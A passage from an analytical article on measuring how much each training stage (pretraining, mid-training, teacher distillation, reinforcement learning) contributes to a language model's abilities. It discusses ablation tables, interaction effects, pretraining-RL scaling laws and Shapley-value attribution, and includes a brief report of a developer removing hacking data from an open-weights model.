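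Removing a stage also removes every interaction it takes part in, so R's removal effect is 2 + 18 + 18 − 18 = 20. Across all three stages, the removal effects count each pair twice and the three-way term three times, so they sum to 37 + 62 − 54 = 45. Addition effects leave the interactions out. Dividing the interactions among the stages requires a convention, usually Shapley values.

When a laboratory loses its teacher, the interactions can matter more than any single effect. Losing T lowers the score by 20 points if curated web data and RL are in place, but by 65 − 22 = 43 points without the curated data. To predict the harm from a cut-off, an outsider therefore has to know what else the laboratory can train on.

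Interactions also depend on the scale used to score the model. If two stages would each raise accuracy from 80% to 95% alone, their interaction is at most 100 − 95 − 95 + 80 = −10 points, even if they teach very different skills, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Near the top of a benchmark, almost any two useful stages will look like substitutes.

### Fewer than all the combinations

There are 2ⁿ combinations of n optional stages, which means eight for three stages and 1,024 for ten. *Rufus-Air* has seven stages after SFT, so testing every combination would take 128 models, not counting repeat runs. Models that start with the same stages can share that part of the training, which saves a lot of compute but doesn't reduce the number of models.

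A much smaller set of arms is the baseline, each stage alone, the full recipe, and the full recipe with each stage removed in turn. For ten stages that is 22 arms. If a stage's removal effect is larger than its addition effect, the other stages on balance make it more valuable, but this design can't show which of them do.

Fractional factorial designs train a balanced part of the table. Half of the example's table consists of the arms W, T, R and W+T+R. Every stage is present in two arms and absent from two, so the analyst estimates a stage's average effect by subtracting one pair's mean from the other's. For R this gives

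$$\frac{22+70}{2} - \frac{30+45}{2} = 8.5$$

These designs are attractive because every estimate uses all four scores, which lowers its standard error. With the same σ of 2, the standard error is 2.0, compared with 2.8 if the developer uses the four runs for the baseline and each stage alone.

The second half of the table (the baseline, W+T, W+R and T+R) gives an average effect of 22.5 for R, while all eight arms together give 15.5. In the first half, R is present exactly when W and T are both present or both absent, so R's estimate includes any effect of that match, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Over the whole table, arms in which W and T match score 7 points lower on average than arms in which they don't. The first half therefore puts R's effect 7 points too low, and the second half, where the pattern is reversed, puts it 7 points too high.

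A fractional design assumes that the aliased interactions are small. With more stages, this assumption can be weaker. For five stages, 16 well-chosen arms out of 32 can separate the main effects and all pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among three or more stages are negligible. Agricultural and industrial experimenters often find that reasonable, but I expect it to fail more often for training stages, because some are prerequisites for others. When either of two stages can meet a third one's prerequisite, as in the example, the three-way interaction is as large as the pairwise ones.

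### Small models as stand-ins

Developers usually run most of their ablations on small models and apply the best recipe to a large one. The Olmo 3 team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer before training the 32-billion version. Many of its data experiments used models with at most 1 billion weights, trained on at most 100 billion tokens.

Models that small often score at the level of random guessing in mathematics and code, so an ablation on them would find that no stage contributes anything. Ettinger and colleagues get around this by measuring how probable the model finds the correct answer:

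$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P_\theta(\text{answer})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}$$

This number falls smoothly as a model improves, long before the model can produce the answer itself. It suits next-token training well but is much less informative about RL, which can only reinforce answers that the model produces.

An ablation on a small proxy model can understate what a stage contributes to a larger one. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on small models failed, and a team that had stopped there would have recorded a contribution of about zero for the stage that later produced R1. RL did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, which is small but specialised in mathematics, so a proxy can mislead because of what it has learned as well as its size.

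Even when a stage helps at both sizes, the amounts can differ. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on writing how-to instructions, scored OLMo 2 checkpoints at two sizes. Mid-training raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 1.59 to 6.39, a gain of 4.8 points, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 10.43 to 22.29, a gain of 11.9 points. The small model's score rose about fourfold and the large model's about twofold, so neither the point gain nor the ratio from the small model would have predicted the large model's result. Post-training then lowered the small model's score slightly, to 5.96. Running the ablation on small models of two or three sizes at least shows whether an effect grows or shrinks with scale.

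### Teacher traces against reinforcement learning

In the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek tested a swap by training one copy of a Qwen base model with RL alone and another with SFT on R1's traces. The preprint reports scores for both on AIME and other tests.

| Test | RL alone | R1's traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 23.3 |
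| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 |

Training on the traces gave higher scores in every comparison, by 3 to 26 points. In the notation of the example, these results fill the T and R cells of a four-cell table. The T+R cell is missing, although the team thought that adding RL "could substantially boost model performance". Without that cell and the base model's own scores, nobody can compute the interaction between teacher data and RL, or say how much the traces would add for a laboratory that does RL afterwards.

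The two arms also differ in more than their source of training signal. The traces averaged 5,355 tokens per sample and totalled 4.3 billion. The team sampled several responses to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones, so the T arm also benefited from answer checking. The T arm's cost leaves out the training of R1, which is fair unless a laboratory would have to build the teacher first.

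The amount of teacher data may not have mattered much. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) distilled a model with fewer than 920 examples that still beat both the base model and models trained with RL alone (*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*). The distilled model used logical connectors far more often and tried more approaches to a problem. So few examples can hardly have taught it much mathematics. They probably drew out skills it had already learned in pretraining. A combination table would show this as a strong positive interaction between pretraining and teacher data.

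An ablation can also swap the teacher model. Lambert reports that the leading open projects on reasoning data have struggled to update their recipes to the strongest teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. Testing a new teacher in a recipe tuned for the old one could therefore understate the new teacher's value, which is the retuning problem again.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a full-size run of RL without SFT, serves as an ablation of R1's longer recipe. Without the extra stages, R1-Zero scored only 1.9 points lower than R1 on AIME, and it did better on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition, with 88.1 against 78.8. But it scored much lower on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions (46.6 against 83.3), and on Aider-Polyglot (12.2 against 53.3). Because the two models' training differs by several stages, these gaps reflect the combined effect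 of those stages.

The first SFT data in that bundle came largely from R1-Zero. The team sampled its answers, kept the correct and readable ones, and had DeepSeek-V3 refine them, with human annotators supplying examples of the desired style. According to the preprint, the main motive was to make the product more pleasant to use. That fits the scores, which changed most on instruction following and format.

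### Scores stage by stage

Most published evidence about training stages comes from comparing successive checkpoints, and its value depends on how many things changed between them. Ettinger and colleagues report that their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, improved after each of SFT, DPO and RL. They also write that the DPO data extends the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone provides and "primes the model for effective reinforcement learning". Scores could rise at every checkpoint whether or not DPO makes RL more effective, so testing the priming claim requires a run that goes from SFT to RL without DPO.

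Post-training as a whole appears to add about 52 points on the MATH benchmark in the Olmo team's figures. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight base model scored 43.8, and Olmo 3.1 Think, which the team built on it, scored 96.2. The team tested base models and finished models with different suites, so the gap includes any difference in test conditions. For mid-training, the team did something closer to an ablation. It judged candidate data mixtures by the quality of the base model and also by how well post-training worked on top of it, which catches a mixture that scores well right after mid-training but does little for the finished model.

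Agent skills, such as fixing a bug in a real code repository over many steps, are difficult to score before post-training because a base model hasn't learned to use an agent's tools. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) score these skills without changing the weights, by showing the base model the first three steps of another agent's work on the task and letting it continue the log as text. The model gets one hint if it submits without editing anything or repeats itself. They used this method to score their own 30-billion-weight model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, through five stages of pretraining.

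| End of stage | What the stage trained on | Context length (tokens) | Bugs fixed, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Higher-quality text, questions and answers | 8,000 | 10.15% |
| 3 | The above kind of training plus agent logs | 32,000 | 27.30% |
| 4 | Agent logs continue | 128,000 | 29.95% |
| 5 | Agent logs continue | 256,000 | 30.65% |

Stage 3 added 17 points, but, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, it both introduced agent logs and raised the training context length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Separating the two effects would take two more arms, one with logs at 8,000 tokens and one without logs at 32,000. Either change could plausibly explain the gain, since the model learns the work directly from the logs, and an agent's record of a task soon exceeds a short context.

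Stage 2 probably contributed more than its checkpoint credit suggests. It raised the share of valid tool calls from 80% to 97%, but few of the model's attempts fixed the bug at that point. In stage 3, tool use stayed reliable, and the model began to edit and test code much more often. An agent that can't call its tools can't fix anything, so some of stage 3's gain may well have depended on stage 2. Measuring how much would require an arm that skips stage 2.

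A stage's measured contribution also depends on the benchmark. Over the last third of stage 3, the bug-fixing score rose by 4.35 points, while the average of the conventional pretraining benchmarks rose by 0.09. An analyst with only the conventional scores would have concluded that the model had stopped learning.

The same study shows how much a base model's score depends on the test format. On a sample of 100 bugs, the Qwen3.5 base model with 35 billion weights fixed 4% when it had to write its steps in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when it could use a looser mix of Markdown and XML. On the full benchmark, it fixed 34%, and the post-trained version fixed 49%. Testing the base model in JSON would have made the gain from post-training look like about 45 points instead of 15. The 15-point gain is also only a rough estimate, because the two versions used different agent programs.

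### Taking the hacking data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot, a frontier-scale developer, published the effect of removing material from a model's training. The launch post on its Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute, including RL across hundreds of domains. Because anyone can download the weights, Moonshot trained the released version without cyberattack-related material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores from Moonshot's internal benchmark of writing exploits for real vulnerabilities. K3 completed 33.3% of the tasks, the version of K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material completed 90.5%, and the released version completed 81%.

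According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a summary of Moonshot's account, Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the mid-training data and to security tasks in RL, removed both, and kept the general coding tasks. Each model had three attempts per task. Because Moonshot removed both together, we can't tell how much of the 9.5 points comes from mid-training and how much from RL.

The score rose by 57.2 points from K3 to the uncut version, and the removed data accounts for 17% of that rise, or 27% in log-odds. Most of the gain survived the removal, probably because ordinary programming tasks also teach skills that hacking needs, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding faults in it and testing a fix. The security data might have added a great deal to a model that had not trained on those tasks. The removal effect was still the right quantity for Moonshot's decision, and it was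 small. The released model still solved more than twice as many of the tasks as its predecessor.

The outside evaluation firm Artificial Analysis also found that the skill rose between versions, from 41% to 64% on its Cyber Index, according to Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. That increase is from K3 to the released model, so it includes the effect of all the additional training as well as the data cuts. Checking the 9.5 points would require the version trained without the data cuts, which Moonshot did not release.

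## Experiments that vary several stages together

An ablation like Moonshot's measures the effect of one change while every other stage is held fixed. To find out how that effect would differ with more pretraining or another mid-training mixture, researchers have to train a grid of models in which several stages vary at once. Such grids cost too much at full size, so researchers have used small models and artificial tasks. Most of them were trying to settle a debate about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it has from pretraining more reliably.

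### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions of the same models after RL on mathematics. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The RL versions scored much higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL version at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning. During one RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

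A base model with 256 tries at a problem may sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved at all. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution was valid from start to finish. They also argue that the base model would have given the RL model's solutions a fairly high probability, but the evidence for this is much weaker because it comes from 16 solutions to each of two problems.

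Unlike the RL models, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's answers stayed well above its base model at every k. Measured at pass@256, teacher data therefore contributes a real gain, while RL contributes nothing or a loss. This undervalues RL, because pass@256 is only useful to someone who can recognise the right answer among 256. A programmer with a good test suite can do that, but a student with a maths problem usually can't, so the RL model is better for the student.

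Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, examined why the curves meet. They drew 256 answers per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RL. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 61% to about 74%, while pass@256 stayed at 97%. The gain came from questions of medium difficulty. Of the 78 questions the base model answered correctly a quarter to half of the time, 83% moved above half after RL. Of the 18 questions it solved one to four times in 256, three dropped to zero and eleven stayed where they were.

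Most of this happens because the model rarely learns from hard questions during RL. In Instella-MoE's training, for example, the model makes eight attempts at each question and learns nothing when all eight fail. For a question it solves on 1% of attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time. For a question it solves on 40% of attempts, the eight include both successes and failures 98% of the time. Nearly every update therefore comes from the easier questions, and those updates can lower the chance of the rare right answer to a hard one.

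But RL did more than train the model to repeat the base model's best answers. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on its own correct answers, its test accuracy rose by 0.8 points. When they fine-tuned it on the RL model's answers instead, accuracy rose by 11.6 points, almost to the RL model's level. The RL model's solutions were better training data, even though it could not solve more of the problems than the base model given enough tries.

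Kim and colleagues also tested what distillation adds. They trained a student on answers from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, but only to questions the student had already solved at least once in 256 tries, so that the answers would teach it a way of reasoning but no new mathematics. Accuracy rose from 60% to 68%, but at large k the student's pass@k curve fell back to the base model's, as happened after RL. A student of the same size trained on 800,000 R1 answers reached a pass@256 of 70.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 56.7% for the base model, which did no better with 512 attempts. The team concluded that distillation extends what a model can do only when it teaches new knowledge.

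That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is poorly controlled. The first student saw at most about 30,000 answers, so the second had more than 25 times as much data, and that data came from a different teacher. The 13-point gap is also only four questions on a 30-question exam.

### Headroom and the edge of competence

Reports that RL does add ability come mostly from tasks that pretraining hardly covers. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, cite two examples. ProRL, a project on prolonged RL, improved models on synthetic puzzles where the base models did badly, and Yuan, Chen and colleagues used RL to teach models to combine functions in ways the base models could not. Zhang and colleagues suspected that each side was right about the tasks it had studied, and designed an experiment that could produce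 both results.

Their models have only 100 million weights, so the team could train many from scratch. A program writes the problems, which are short stories about quantities such as the number of schools in several towns. Each story encodes a graph of arithmetic steps, and the number of operations sets the difficulty. The team could therefore choose exactly which difficulties and kinds of story to include in each training stage. An answer counts only if every step and the final number are right, which rules out lucky guesses.

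Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The pretrained model could solve almost all such problems within 128 attempts. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran RL separately on four ranges of difficulty.

As Yue and colleagues also found, RL raised pass@1 on problems that pretraining had covered but did not change pass@128. This held whichever range the RL data came from. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points whenever the RL training problems had 11 to 14 operations. RL made little progress on problems with 17 to 20 operations because the model almost never earned a reward, and on easy problems because there was little left to learn.

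So RL extends what a model can solve when two conditions hold. Pretraining must have left headroom, meaning problems the model can't yet solve even in many attempts, and the RL problems must lie at what the team calls the edge of competence, where the model fails on most attempts but succeeds on a few. A developer can find these problems by sampling the model's attempts, but has to repeat the search as the model improves and different problems fall at the edge.

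Because of the headroom condition, a laboratory that improves its pretraining data can make its RL stage appear to contribute less without changing that stage. Zhang and colleagues kept the RL stage fixed and varied the share of harder problems (8 to 10 operations) in pretraining. With a share of 20%, RL added more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Raising the share further improved the finished model but reduced RL's gain. In the previous section's terms, pretraining and RL change from complements to substitutes as pretraining improves.

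RL also needs some relevant pretraining to build on. In another experiment, pretraining consisted almost entirely of stories about animals in zoos, at every difficulty, plus a few stories about schools that needed only two operations. RL then used both kinds of story in equal amounts, with up to 20 operations. When school stories made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to teach the model to solve them. At 1%, the model learned to solve school stories with as many as 20 operations, and the gain in pass@128 reached 60 points.

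About 100 million tokens of that corpus, or one per cent, are very easy problems. Without them, the RL stage contributes almost nothing to performance on school stories, so removing those tokens would have the same effect as removing the RL stage.

The 1% figure is the lowest level that worked among the four the team tried (0, 0.1, 1 and 10%), and it depends on what the examples contain. When the school stories in pretraining covered the full range of difficulty, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even if RL included no school stories. But when pretraining contained only easy school stories, at 1%, RL on zoo stories alone transferred very little, and the large improvement came when about a tenth of the RL problems were school stories.

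### Splitting a budget between mid-training and RL

Comparing mid-training with RL at equal compute requires a common unit. Zhang and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the multiplications and additions a computer performs. For a model with P weights, running one token forward through the model takes about 2P operations, and the backward pass that computes the weight changes takes about 4P. Ordinary next-token training needs both, so it takes about 6P operations per token.

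RL with the common algorithm GRPO handles each token more often. Generating it costs 2P. A reference copy of the model, which keeps the new version from drifting too far, reads it for another 2P, and the training pass costs 6P. The total is 10P, or 5/3 of the cost of a mid-training token. If N is the number of problems, r the number of attempts at each and L the length of a problem and its answer in tokens, RL costs as much as

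$$T_{\text{RL}} = \frac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L$$

tokens of mid-training. In the team's set-up, 100 steps of RL with 1,024 problems per step, six attempts each and 2,048 tokens per attempt come to 2.1 billion tokens. (The paper's main text pairs these 100 steps with 1 billion tokens of mid-training, but its formula and its appendix give 2.1 billion.)

The rule also works for real models. Instella-MoE's RL stage included about 700,000 attempts. If they averaged 2,000 tokens, the stage used roughly as much compute as 2.4 billion mid-training tokens. The actual mid-training used about 100 billion tokens. However, the rule measures operations, not time, and a chip may take longer to do the same number of operations in one stage than in another.

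Using this exchange rate, Zhang and colleagues compared five recipes with the same budget, of which 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% went to RL and the rest to mid-training. Both stages used the same mixture of problems, most of which had 11 to 14 operations. The best recipe depended on the test.

| Test problems | Measure | Best share of compute for RL |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 14 operations | pass@1 | 20% |
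| 15 to 20 operations | pass@1 | 80% |
| 15 to 20 operations | pass@128, budget of 4.2 billion tokens | 80% |
| 15 to 20 operations | pass@128, 8.4 billion tokens or more | 100% |

In the team's main comparison, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. With a larger budget and pass@128 as the measure, the replacement effect of mid-training was negative, meaning that the same compute helped more when used for RL. Perhaps the larger budget let the RL-only model progress to the harder problems without the worked solutions from mid-training.

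Evidence from ordinary language models also suggests that mid-training determines how well a model responds to RL. Researchers had noticed that Qwen models improve far more under RL than Meta's Llama models do. According to Zhang and colleagues, *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that Llama models given mid-training on structured reasoning data perform about as well after RL as stronger Qwen base models. The same RL recipe would therefore appear to contribute much more on one base model than on another. Most academic studies start from a base model released by someone else, which may already include mid-training, and they attribute to RL whatever gains that mid-training made possible.

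### A law for pretraining and RL together

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to measure how pretraining changes the gains from RL. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games recorded as sequences of moves. In SFT, the models learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In RL, they solved chess puzzles and received a reward only if every move was correct. The RL experiments cover 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of four sizes from 20 million to 680 million weights.

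The law that the team fitted to these 36 runs is

$$R(C_{\text{RL}},N,T) = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, N is the number of weights, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL is the compute spent on RL, in FLOPs. L_pt is the pretraining loss, the average −log P of the next token in games the model has not seen, so lower is better. The team set C_ref, a reference amount of RL compute, to 10²⁰ FLOPs, the top of the range it tested.

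The term f gives the score that a model with a given pretraining loss reaches after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL. The fitted curve is

$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85\,L}$$

so lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the predicted score from 24% to 43%. The term g is the slope, the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. It has the form

$$g(N,T) = \alpha + \beta\log_{10}T + \gamma\log_{10}N$$

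The team refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time, and β ranged from 0.016 to 0.019 and γ from 0.004 to 0.014. Ten times as many pretraining tokens therefore increase the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute by about 1.7 points, and a larger model increases it by somewhat less.

Because f already includes 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL, it is not pretraining's part of the score, and the second term is not RL's part. Reading them that way would imply that RL lowered the score of any run with less than 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL, since the second term is negative for those runs.

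The correlations can also be misread. Across the runs, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score after RL strengthened from −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs of RL to −0.99 at 10²⁰. Pretraining loss therefore predicts nearly all of the ranking among models that have had the same amount of RL, but this doesn't mean that pretraining supplied nearly all of the score.

The slope is where the stages interact. Take a model of fixed size, two amounts of pretraining T₁ < T₂ and two amounts of RL compute C₁ < C₂. The gain from RL is R at C₂ minus R at C₁. The term f does not depend on C_RL, so it cancels, and so does C_ref:

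$$R(C_2,T)-R(C_1,T) = g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

The interaction effect is the gain from RL at T₂ minus the gain from RL at T₁:

$$I = \big[g(N,T_2)-g(N,T_1)\big]\log_{10}\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \beta\,\log_{10}\frac{T_2}{T_1}\,\log_{10}\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

Since β is positive, RL improves a better-pretrained model more, and this extra gain belongs to neither stage alone. It would be zero only if β were zero, meaning that the slope was the same however long pretraining lasted.

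Suppose that after 1 billion pretraining tokens, f is 20% and g is 5 points per tenfold increase, and that after 10 billion, f is 35% and g is 6.7 points. The difference in g is in line with the fitted β. The predicted scores are as follows.

| Pretraining tokens | RL compute 10¹⁸ | RL compute 10²⁰ | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 billion | 21.6 | 35.0 | 13.4 |
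| Gain from pretraining | 11.6 | 15.0 | |

Going from the weakest model to the strongest adds 25 points. RL accounts for 10 of those points (40%) when measured from the shorter pretraining and 13.4 (54%) when measured from the longer pretraining. Both figures come from the same law with the same constants, and the 3.4-point difference is the interaction between pretraining and RL.

The interaction can also change sign with the scale of measurement. In log-odds, RL's gain in this example is 0.81 after the shorter pretraining and 0.67 after the longer, so longer pretraining seems to make RL slightly less effective. Shen and colleagues fitted their law to pass@1, and the claim that pretraining makes RL more productive holds on that scale.

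The law also holds only over a limited range, because a score can't keep rising by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase. A full learning curve would be S-shaped. The team used a straight line because fitting the S-curve's upper limit would have taken much longer RL runs, with about ten times as much compute for the larger models. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models were already near the maximum score, so their slopes were small and the rule that more pretraining means a steeper slope broke down. Zhang and colleagues' models lost room to improve in the same way.

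### The best share for RL

The law can also be used to search for the best way to divide a budget. In the measured runs of the 20-million-weight model, RL's share of compute in the best-performing combinations rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. For larger models, the team used the fitted law to estimate that the best share is about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-weight model first becomes the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-weight model does. Early on, starting RL sooner can't make up for weak pretraining, but later, further pretraining helps less and RL becomes the better use of additional compute.

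At the best split of compute between two stages, moving a little from one to the other would leave the score unchanged. But a stage that takes 28% of the budget may have contributed much more or much less than 28% of the score.

Those shares apply to pass@1. RL did little to improve pass@16 except in the smallest model, and extra pretraining was often a better use of compute. To see why, Shen and colleagues compared the probabilities of individual moves before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. RL therefore finds some answers that were nearly absent before, which supports the researchers who say it adds ability. But the wrong moves it strengthens help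 keep pass@16 flat, which supports Yue and colleagues.

The team then pretrained a language model of 1 billion weights, mostly on mathematical web text, and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Each checkpoint went through the same SFT and then RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher score after RL, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. This is decent evidence for the part of the law that concerns T, but the experiment used only one model size, so it can't test the part that concerns N.

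### When fine-tuning also competes for compute

Shen and colleagues kept SFT the same in every run, so they traded RL off only against pretraining. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* trades off all three stages. Pretraining teaches a simple mathematical system which features of its input carry information. The system then makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. SFT corrects each decision separately, using labels that are sometimes wrong. RL gives a reward only if every decision is right.

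If each decision is right with probability P and a reward requires all T decisions in a series to be right (T no longer means tokens), the chance of a reward is P to the power T. With 12 decisions, a system that is right 60% of the time earns a reward in 0.2% of its attempts, and one that is right 90% of the time earns a reward in 28%. RL alone therefore starts with a long period of little improvement, which SFT shortens. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 on GSM8K. RL without SFT stayed near zero at first, while the versions that had gone through SFT improved sooner.

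With small budgets, pretraining plus SFT beats pretraining plus RL, and with large budgets the order reverses because the errors in the SFT labels start to matter. Using all three stages is best throughout. Pretraining takes the largest share of compute at every budget the researchers tried. RL's best share rises and then falls as the budget grows, whereas it rose steadily in the chess models. This is probably because SFT can use more compute in the analytical model, where longer SFT improves the final result of RL, but could not in the chess experiments.

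*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, another theoretical analysis, finds instead that SFT works best with a small number of challenging examples, because too much SFT weakens useful structure from pretraining. The analytical model can't represent this damage because it freezes the features learned in pretraining. Neither result establishes how long SFT should be for a real model.

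A model's performance after SFT may also be a poor guide to its performance after RL. *An Analytical Model* cites two 2026 experiments in which higher accuracy after SFT did not mean better results after RL. The chess models of Shen and colleagues had a similar trade-off. SFT on bare moves gave a higher pass@1 than SFT on written-out continuations, but the team chose the continuations because they gave larger models a higher pass@16, and so more correct solutions for RL to reinforce. The team did not run RL on the bare-move version, so it is unknown whether this choice led to better results. However, when Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on chess using SFT and then RL, several measurements at the end of SFT, including test scores and the rate of made-up claims, predicted its strength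 after RL.

### From small models to frontier models

Small testbeds give researchers control that no frontier laboratory has over its own pipeline. Zhang and colleagues know which problems their models have seen, so they can tell why RL fails on school stories. With web text, the same failure could have many causes. The drawback is that the tasks are narrow and every answer can be checked. The chess vocabulary has 81 tokens, and a chess model needs no knowledge of the world. Shen and colleagues warn that their fitted constants are not "quantitative predictions for language models".

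The team's own tests show that its predictions quickly lose accuracy outside the measured range. When the team left out all runs of one model size and predicted them from the other three, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the 680-million-weight model, which was larger than any model in the fit. That model is only 3.3 times the size of the next largest. The larger version of Olmo 3 is 47 times the size of the 680-million-weight model, and is still small compared with the leading models. Figures such as the 28% share for RL or the 1% threshold for exposure therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold outside the experiments that produced them.

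The directions of the effects have better support. In two very different tasks and in a 1-billion-weight language model, RL's gain depended on what pretraining supplied. DeepSeek's early failures with RL on smaller base models are consistent with this.

For a frontier model, this suggests estimating RL's contribution separately for each kind of task. School mathematics is common on the web and leaves little room for improvement, so RL mostly makes existing skill more reliable. Long tasks with software tools are rarer in web text, and RL may well add much more. Yue and colleagues drew their conclusion from open models with fairly short RL runs, and they said that larger scale and many-step interaction with an environment might overturn it.

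None of these grids varies teacher data and RL together, which is a large gap for the dispute over Chinese models. Kim and colleagues trained RL models and distilled models separately and never applied RL to a distilled one. The chess models all learned from continuations written out by the same pretrained model of 200 million weights, so the teacher's effect can't be separated out. A grid with and without the teacher's answers, at several levels of RL compute, would show whether those answers raise the score by a fixed amount, make RL more productive, or give an early lead that RL alone would eventually close. In the last case, cutting off the teacher would hurt a laboratory with little compute far more than one with plenty.

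## Splitting a joint gain with Shapley values

When training stages interact, a stage's share of the joint gain depends on the order in which the analyst adds the stages to the recipe. In the example built on the chess law, RL's share was 40% when the analyst added it before the extra pretraining and 54% when the analyst added it after, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either order.

In the invented combination table from the section on ablation, the baseline model scored 20. Adding one stage raised the score to 30 for curated web data (W), 45 for teacher data (T) or 22 for RL (R). Adding two raised it to 50 (W+T), 50 (W+R) or 65 (T+R), and adding all three raised it to 70. The three stages can be added in six orders. Each row below shows one order and the points each stage adds in that order.

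| Order | W | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, T, R | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| W, R, T | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| T, W, R | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| T, R, W | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| R, W, T | 28 | 20 | 2 |
| R, T, W | 5 | 43 | 2 |
| Average | 10.5 | 25.5 | 14 |

Every row adds up to 50 points, but W's credit ranges from 5 to 28. RL does little until the model has some data to build on, so if RL comes first, the next stage gets credit for the gain from combining the two. Bank forecasters face the same problem when explaining why a forecast changed between two runs. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that changing the inputs one at a time allocates the interactions according to whatever order the analyst chose.

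### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over all the orders, as in the bottom row of the table, for games whose players can form coalitions. The result is called the Shapley value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the players are training stages and a coalition is any subset of them.

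If N is the set of n stages and v(S) is the score of the model trained with the subset S, the Shapley value of stage i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what stage i adds to the stages in S. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orders in which exactly those stages come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the stages before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the ones after it. With three stages, the weight is 1/3 when i comes first or last and 1/6 for each of the two cases in between, so for RL

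$$\phi_R = \tfrac13(2) + \tfrac16(20) + \tfrac16(20) + \tfrac13(20) = 14$$

This gives W 21% of the 50-point gain, T 51% and R 28%. RL's share would have been 4% based on its addition effect of 2 points, and 40% based on its removal effect of 20 points.

Averaging also reduces noise. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, as in the ablation section, and each of the eight models gets one run, each Shapley value has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for a removal effect. Using all eight runs to estimate one removal effect would reduce its standard error to 1.4 points, but the analyst would learn nothing about the other stages.

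### What the axioms require

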